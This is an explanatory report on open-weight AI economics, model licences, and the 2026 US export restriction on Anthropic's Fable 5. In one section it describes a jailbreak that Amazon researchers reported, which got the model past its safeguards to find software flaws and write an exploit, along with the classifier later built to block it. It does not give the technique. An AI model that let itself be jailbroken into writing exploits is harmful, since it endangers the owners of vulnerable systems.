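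That gap doesn't measure who can afford good AI. Most businesses could pay more than $12 a month for each employee if they saw a use for it, and the top 1% probably includes many software companies that run agents all day. Rich firms provide better evidence that cost limits access. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some companies now give employees a cheaper model by default. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53% at its August peak to 45% in early September. These companies told Ramp that the cheaper models still worked very well, so they seem to be giving up little.

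In September, businesses paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens to OpenAI and 90 cents to Anthropic, according to Ramp figures reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI all year and still had more business customers, which suggests that many buyers will pay extra for a model they prefer.

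Ord's prediction that heavy inference would make open-weight models less attractive has been less accurate. In November 2025, these models made up most of the cheap and mid-priced options that offered the best value on GPQA, although closed models still had the highest scores. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models also cost less to run than the closed models they roughly matched. They remain attractive even when they need heavy inference because users can buy it from competing hosts.

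But few American businesses seem to use open-weight models. Only 3.6% of the firms in Ramp's data paid for a service that offers them, and some of those may have used it only for closed models. Ramp doesn't think open-weight models are driving the fall in prices, but Silicon Data's head of research told Phillips that customers switching to them explains part of it. Open-weight models can also lower prices for people who never use them, as they seem to have done with Luna.

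A shortage of computing capacity could slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That should push prices up, but they fell over the following months. In August and September, business spending on tokens stayed flat in Ramp's data even though businesses used more of them, apparently because prices were lower.

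### Running the largest open-weight models

People who run a model on their own hardware don't pay for tokens, but they need enough memory to hold its weights. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces the memory needed but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes and cost just under $2,500 in August 2025. Holding the weights would take 44 of these cards, which would cost about $110,000 at that price.

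Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of published files would fill 49 gaming cards, and the model needs more memory for the text it is working on. Gaming cards also exchange data slowly, so a model spread over dozens of them would run poorly. Data-centre chips have much faster connections, but holding the files would take at least twelve H200s, which would cost about $384,000 at early 2025 prices.

Renting makes more sense for most organisations. Sixteen data-centre chips at $3 an hour each cost about $35,000 a month. That is far too much for a student, but a company in Ramp's top 1% spends that much on AI for about five employees. Such a company could save a lot if hundreds of employees shared the machines and kept them busy, but it would also need engineers to run the system and would pay for idle chips at night and at weekends.

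A private user rarely saves money by running a model on their own computer, because the computer has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it writes. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, that is about 40 gigabytes per token. A MacBook Pro from 2025 can move 546 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 14 tokens a second, and in practice it manages 8 to 12. A commercial host can read the weights once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time, so each customer pays for only a small part of the work.

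Models that use only some of their weights for each token run much faster. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and writes 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. Even at 50 tokens a second, it would take 28 hours to write the 5 million output tokens of the job priced earlier, which GPT-6 Luna would write for $3.50. Most people who run models at home therefore do it for reasons other than cost, such as keeping their data private or avoiding a company's restrictions.

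### What fits on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched scores that frontier models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to train them for particular benchmarks.

Small models have improved a lot since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the period. On one version of Artificial Analysis' main index, the best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The article calls this more than two doublings of intelligence, but a score of 20 on this index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The article also doesn't give scores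 for closed models, so it can't show whether the lag in months has changed.

The article's most useful result for owners of gaming cards is for Qwen3.6 27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. The model scored 46 and takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, less than half the memory of an RTX 5090. Someone with one card could therefore run a far better model than any that fit on a laptop with four times the memory seven months earlier. The scores come from uncompressed versions, and the article estimates that compression lowers the score of such a model by one to three points. Long conversations also slow the model down and use more memory.

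The model that scored 47 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. A volunteer made it fit on the laptop by storing most of the weights in about 2 bits each and the most sensitive parts in 8 bits. The compressed model takes up 81 gigabytes, too much for a gaming graphics card, and scores only one point higher than Qwen3.6 27B.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier ability would probably become widely available without restrictions in less than a year. That is plausible for answering science questions, but less so for long and difficult tasks, on which open-weight models of any size have lagged further behind. The models that worry security researchers most are also too large for one gaming card. GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, has 743 billion weights and would need about 372 gigabytes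 of memory at 4 bits per weight. Twelve gaming cards could hold it and would cost about $30,000 at the 2025 price. Few hobbyists would spend that much, but an established criminal group could, and no company would see what the group asked the model to do.

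## Why do some companies publish their models, and why do some stop?

A company that publishes a model gives away something that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to build. Anyone with enough hardware can then sell access to it, and the developer earns nothing from those sales unless its licence requires payment. Several companies publish anyway because they earn their money elsewhere or expect the free model to bring in customers.

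### How a free model can make money

A company benefits when other things its customers need to use with its product become cheap. Nvidia sells chips, so every good free model gives people another reason to buy them. In their July podcast, Lambert and Brand called Nvidia the stable player among American publishers of open-weight models. The American start-up Thinking Machines had just released its first open-weight model, Inkling, which has a trillion weights. It also sells a fine-tuning service, so it can earn money from people who want to adapt Inkling.

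Z.ai sells access to the same models it gives away. In August 2026 it published GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to TMTPost's *免费的代价*, a Chinese business analysis, Z.ai's API and developer platform brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Few people can run a large model themselves, so many who like the free one will pay a company to run it for them. Z.ai is betting they will choose its service, although other hosts can offer the same model for less.

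The company only recently began to depend on this bet. 李 (2026) reports in *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* that 74% of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own hardware.

Moonshot AI kept its original Kimi model closed, but it attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later versions, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. By July 2026 so many people wanted Kimi K3 that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve some of that demand. It also brought in customers who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company but were willing to run a Chinese model on their own computers.

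Attention helps a company raise money too. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and by the end of the month it had completed a funding round of more than $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation. Investors must have agreed to much of the round before the weights came out, so the release probably didn't bring in the money, but they knew Moonshot intended to publish and invested anyway.

Governments that want AI under national control have reasons to prefer open weights. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects countries to turn to open models as the only way to get started. In September the Saudi company HUMAIN released an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax. MiniMax built it by training its open-weight M3 on more than a trillion additional tokens of Arabic text. MiniMax had published M3 in June, which let potential customers like HUMAIN examine it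 before ordering.

Publishing may also help companies recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them. This is probably a minor motive for most companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic hire excellent researchers while publishing much less.

### Meta's changes of direction

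In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". As Epoch AI summarises it, Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve as outside developers work on them. The essay also argued that giving the models away cost Meta no revenue, because Meta earned its money from advertising and didn't sell access to its models.

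Meta has changed course twice since then.

| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion weights, and argued for openness |
| April 2026 | Released Muse Spark as a closed model |
| 10 August 2026 | Published the small model Muse Glimmer and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Early September 2026 | Released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights |
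| 15 October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open |
| October 2026 | Kept Muse Wonder, a stronger model, closed |

Meta still made most of its money from advertising in April 2026, so a loss of that income can't explain the first change. But it had become interested in selling access to its models. Muse Spark 1.1, released within the next few months, was the first model on Meta's new paid API.

Llama had also helped Meta's competitors. Lambert writes that while Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China experimented on it, and what they learned influenced later models. By early 2026 researchers mostly used Alibaba's Qwen, and the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

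Safety seems a weaker explanation for Meta's decision in April. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark led on some health tests but fell short in coding and in working as an agent, the abilities that matter most for hacking. Meta might still have worried about what people could do with the model once they removed its safeguards. But only four months later, it promised to publish a newer version.

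Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta returned to openness to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company whose model is slightly behind the best can't charge as much for it, so it gives up less by publishing the model and may gain more from the attention.

Free models also put pressure on the prices of companies that rely on selling access. Zuckerberg has called other labs' pricing "very extreme", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can use advertising revenue to subsidise its models, which Anthropic can't do.

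Zuckerberg instead gave political reasons in an essay published with Muse Glimmer. He warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The essay also opposed restrictions on foreign open models and argued that the United States should make better ones. These arguments may be sincere, but they suit Meta's position in the market, and Meta was less enthusiastic about them in April.

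*Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta said on 10 August it would publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It took more than nine weeks. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would ever publish the weights.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta gave it extra safety training before publishing it. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, said Muse Wonder stayed closed for security and performance reasons.

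Meta would probably have kept its strongest model closed for commercial reasons alone, since that model is both the most dangerous to publish and the most valuable to sell. Meta has promised an independent board, which Zuckerberg said will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them. If the board approves a model and Meta still keeps it closed, safety will be a less convincing explanation.

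### Companies that opened up after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed other companies how much attention an open model could attract. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had been committed to closed models, but it published ERNIE 4.5 that June and cited DeepSeek as one of its reasons. When it announced ERNIE 5.0 in November, it offered the model only through its own services. In April 2026, Epoch AI was unsure whether Baidu had gone back to closed models for good.

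Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a public Q&A that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The release carried little commercial risk because OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days later, and customers who wanted its best model still had to pay for it.

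Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models and kept the best ones closed. This suits a company that rents out computing, because developers who learn to use a small free Qwen model may later become cloud customers. Alibaba has sold its most advanced model only through its own cloud. Lambert and Brand think the small models have been very successful at winning developers.

Alibaba seemed to be moving further towards closed releases in April 2026, but in July it announced that its next large model would have open weights. The same month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country to openness in AI. Alibaba may have been responding to its competitor, its government or both.

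The French company Mistral has also changed its policy more than once. It kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, published the second for research only, and released Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025. Many of its customers are European companies and governments that don't want to depend on an American service, so a model they can run themselves is easier to sell to them.

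| Company | Main source of income | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Publishes some models, keeps the strongest closed |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Publishes most models and has promised to publish its next large one |
| Baidu | Search advertising and cloud computing | Has published ERNIE 4.5, later policy unclear |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API sales | Has published gpt-oss, keeps its leading models closed |
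| Mistral | Services for businesses and governments | Has published Large 4 |
| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | Has published Ergo |

Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo both came out in the last months of 2026. Amazon had sold its earlier Nova models only through its cloud. It can profit from Ergo whenever customers rent Amazon's computers to run it, so it gives up less by publishing than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

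The leading labs don't publish even their older models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) attributes this partly to their fear of distillation. Once published, an old model can also compete with the cheaper models a lab still sells. Google and OpenAI have avoided this problem by building separate, weaker models to give away.

### What large companies may not do with an open-weight model

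The licence of an open-weight model may forbid some uses. A hobbyist can ignore the terms with little risk, but a large company usually can't, because it has customers and auditors, and it has money that the developer could sue for.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page sets out two conditions for big companies. First, if a company gives others direct access to a model, for example through an API, and it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Second, any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

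The $20 million limit counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from other products. Amazon would therefore need an agreement before selling any access to K3. It would also need one to put K3 in its own shopping assistant, because the rule covers every commercial use by a company of this kind. A retailer of the same size that didn't sell access to models could do the same without an agreement, but would probably have to display the name.

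Neither condition applies to purely internal use. A bank can run K3 to help its own programmers without paying Moonshot or telling it.

| Model | When a large company needs permission | When it must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Never | Never |
| gpt-oss | Never | Never |
| Kimi K3 | If it sells access to models and has over $20 million in yearly revenue | If the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
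| MiniMax M3 | If the product earns over $20 million a year | In all commercial products |

MiniMax also requires smaller commercial users of M3 to send it a notice, and forbids military use. Meta says Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Tencent's licences excluded everyone in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea until it published a recent Hunyuan model under a standard permissive licence.

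Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). MiniMax has both tightened and loosened its terms. Its *Non-Commercial License* (2026) for the earlier M2.7 required written permission for any commercial use, so M3's terms are looser, though still far from open-source. The developer site BestHub links the stricter terms to Chinese cloud companies, which had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran on other companies' open models.

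Moonshot is trying to earn money from its licence. In August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3, and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from it, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). TMTPost reports that such a deal is hard to write because large customers often buy K3 as a small part of a cloud contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and the two sides have to agree how much of the bill is for K3. Moonshot also needs usage records to check what it is owed, but the cloud companies have to keep their customers' data private.

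The licence may also keep K3's price up by weakening competition between hosts, which usually holds prices close to cost. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host that paid Moonshot 30% would keep $10.50 of that $15, leaving less room for discounts. But these were first-day prices, and K3 is expensive to run, so the licence may not be the main reason.

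Signing contracts exposes Moonshot to a new risk. American officials may find it hard to ban downloads of a public file, but they have much clearer powers over a business deal with a Chinese company.

### Chinese models inside American companies

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and published a joint report on 20 November 2026. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

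The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model offered the performance companies wanted at a similar price. These findings are more convincing because the committees are critical of Chinese AI and might have preferred to blame deception. The findings also match what companies told Ramp about switching to cheaper models. A customer service chatbot may handle millions of conversations, so a small difference in price adds up.

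It is harder to establish how common this is. The committees described Chinese models as widely used across the American economy but admitted that much of the use is hard to track. TMTPost reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models were processing more than 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter. But most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out, so that figure greatly overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market. Ramp's figure of 3.6% of businesses is probably too low, because it misses companies that run a downloaded model themselves. Three well-known companies use these models, but we can't infer from them how many other large firms do.

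The committees went further and argued that China publishes models to make other countries dependent on them. They compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees' evidence includes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with products that customers find hard to switch away from. The committees believe the new licence fees show that China has begun to profit from that dependence.

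This is good evidence that some Chinese officials want foreign companies to depend on Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that the companies publish their models for that reason. Moonshot opened its models after a closed one failed, and Interconnected attributes Moonshot's new licence to the high cost of training. TMTPost also finds that each company's licence depends on how it earns money. Z.ai sells its own API and sets almost no conditions, while Moonshot depends more on other hosts and asks them to pay. The licences would probably differ less if a government plan had set their terms.

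State support still matters, because a company that has it can give away more for longer than one that has to make a profit soon. According to the committees, Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and state investment funds and subsidised computing help keep them going. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

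People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, draws a different conclusion from the same demand, presenting the talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google as evidence that what American companies want conflicts with Washington's warnings (*US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3*, 2026). The outlet has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the talks do suggest that large American companies saw a market for K3.

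The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or the developer's government bans exports. A company that rents the model can often switch to another one from the same host, but the committees estimate that replacing a model can take months, and Lambert has found that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it. Companies therefore do depend on Chinese models, but mostly for future versions. A company that has built its software around Kimi will want the next version, and may have to accept worse terms to get it.

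The committees also wrote that Beijing "has reportedly considered" restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. This seems to conflict with Xi's July commitment to openness, but China could do both by encouraging companies to publish most of their models while restricting overseas access to the best. Alibaba has long done much the same for commercial reasons.

### How much depends on a few companies

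In July, Lambert and Brand named Moonshot and Z.ai as the leading open-weight developers, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax as close competitors. All five are Chinese. Lambert guessed that an American company would join them by late November, and Meta may have done so in October with Muse Spark Open.

Nobody can recall published weights, so each of these companies can only decide whether to publish its next model. That decision matters a great deal because models become outdated quickly. If everyone had stopped publishing in early 2026, the gap of about 8 points on Epoch AI's index would have grown to about 22 within a year at the recent rate of progress.

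Companies are unlikely to all stop publishing their models at once for commercial reasons, because they earn money in different ways. If Moonshot closed its next model to increase its revenue, Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta or Amazon could gain customers by continuing to publish. The public would probably lose a few months of progress but still have access to new models. An order from Beijing would be more serious, because it could stop all five leading Chinese developers at once.

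American companies might not fill that gap reliably. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that developers can't plan around. A hospital can build a system on Muse Spark Open, but Meta hasn't promised to publish a better model.

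## When do governments decide who gets access?

Developers usually decide who can use their models, within limits that governments set through sanctions and chip export controls. In June 2026 the US government went further by barring foreigners from two Anthropic models already on sale. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit its newest models to a few customers. Both measures worked because customers could reach the models only through the companies' services. Governments have much less power over weights that a developer has already published.

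### From a voluntary review to a compulsory order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models.

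Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get it early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports described, so the public could wait longer. The order also rules out using this section of its text to create a compulsory licence for new models.

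Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two models under a different law. Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June and given vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June it received a letter barring foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

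The order also affected businesses that had built the models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for sales tools and coding programs that called either model automatically. A company could break the rules if its software passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, even if that employee had no Claude account.

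Commerce lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because its users were few and already vetted. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

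On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, but offered them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this limit and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that about 20 customers had access, all approved by the administration. OpenAI later put the models on general sale.

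### The jailbreak that Amazon reported

Commerce's letter to Anthropic did not explain the danger in detail. The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, whom *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes at length. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that made the model work as a "cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused.

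The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit.

Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computers, so it probably wasn't trying to hurt the company when it raised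 the alarm. It could still have overestimated what its researchers had found.

Officials may have had other concerns. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. A ban on foreign users would make more sense as a response to that access, if it happened, than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well.

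The public evidence suggests this jailbreak was minor. But only the safeguards stop an ordinary customer from using Fable 5's full hacking ability, so a government could reasonably want proof that they work. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats them broadly.

Anthropic's poor relations with the administration make the motive harder to judge. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking capabilities. But officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests Anthropic was not their only concern. They gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request, perhaps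 because Anthropic had turned down earlier requests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

### Objections from companies and experts

Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe models under a law with clear standards and a fair process, but argued that the June order had neither. It also warned that the standard behind the order would prevent every frontier developer from releasing new models, because every model's safeguards have some narrow weakness.

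OpenAI complied with the government's request but opposed making such arrangements permanent. It argued that they keep the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It accepted this one because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a general release.

Two American policy groups criticised the government's method. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that every AI model will have flaws that need repair, and asked whether officials could now shut a model down each time somebody reported a flaw. CEPA objected that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before its launch. "Cleared" may be too strong, because Anthropic says it worked with the government to test the safeguards but doesn't claim that officials approved the release.

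Some critics abroad saw the order as proof that Washington could cut off its allies at will. The French law professor Christakis rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. European customers still lost the model without warning or any say in the decision.

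The government got some of what it wanted. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about a company whose main product the government could switch off.

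### Does a foreigner's question to an AI model count as an export?

American export law covers some software and technical information as well as goods. A company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control an AI model.

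Commerce relied on two legal provisions in its letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skills gave Commerce some factual basis for that worry, but knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

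It is also unclear whether customers received any controlled technology. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software on a company's remote computers is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring some remote use under export law. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

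Commerce could reply that distillation lets a customer extract some of a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because it would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly than object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can partly work out a program's source code, the readable form that programmers write, from its object code. Yet the rules say that giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export.

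Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument that an answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking answers about hacking, but would not easily justify the June order, which also stopped a Canadian accountant from asking Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Because Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, the court may never rule on whether they were legal. This administration or another could therefore send a similar letter, and the company that received it would have to obey it before contesting it.

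### Where a government can still act after publication

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are a file that one person can give to another. But weights are also the hardest thing for a government to control once a developer has published them. Officials could cut off every user of a hosted model by writing to one company, but they may not have the legal power to do it.

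If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Commerce's letter three days later could have shut down Anthropic's own service, but it could not have stopped people from running their own copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are poorly prepared for models that no one can withdraw after release.

American rules also treat published material more leniently. Export controls generally don't apply to software that its developer has made freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list but left out published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. The constitutional right to free speech may also limit controls, although *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*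 (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

A government can still restrict the businesses through which most people get published models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work if they target the right "chokepoints". *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says an American ban could take effect at download sites such as Hugging Face and at cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

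| Where a government could act | Who would lose access | Who could avoid the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | Everyone | Nobody, unless the weights leak |
| Download sites | Casual users and law-abiding companies | Anyone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
| Cloud companies | Users without their own hardware | Groups with their own chips, and customers of foreign clouds |
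| Chip exports | Buyers in the restricted country | Buyers who smuggle chips or rent computers abroad |

Restrictions on cloud companies would work better for Kimi K3 than they would have for LLaMA in 2023, because Kimi K3 is so large that most of its users depend on a company to host it. GLM-5.3 is harder to restrict this way, because a criminal group could afford the hardware to run a compressed copy.

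MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous open-weight models to gun control, which doesn't disarm every criminal but makes guns harder to get. The comparison works for ordinary companies, which would stop using an illegal model to avoid problems with their auditors, but less well for a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy and can duplicate it freely. Bans on hosting and downloads would therefore reduce everyday misuse more than they would hinder the most capable attackers. MacCarthy accepts that the United States would need help from other countries, especially China.

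A government has the most control over a model before the developer publishes it. The US government could try to stop Meta from publishing its next model, though a court might object, and the Chinese government could try to stop Moonshot AI. Neither government can stop a developer in the other's country.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the voluntary review framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration didn't plan to publish it.

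The best account of the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that are among the most capable and pose a risk to national security, though one person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither condition clearly. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies test it in a high-security environment. The companies at the meeting agreed to take part.

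The developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. This limit could matter more than the 30 days, since companies often use a new model internally for months before releasing it. But if a company submits a model only when it is almost ready to launch, its staff will already have done most of their internal work with it.

Several critics doubt that the review is voluntary. MacCarthy points out that a company that refuses can expect export controls or another penalty. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the review a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, objected to the secrecy because the public can't judge whether companies follow rules it hasn't seen. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian agency in charge of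 the review.

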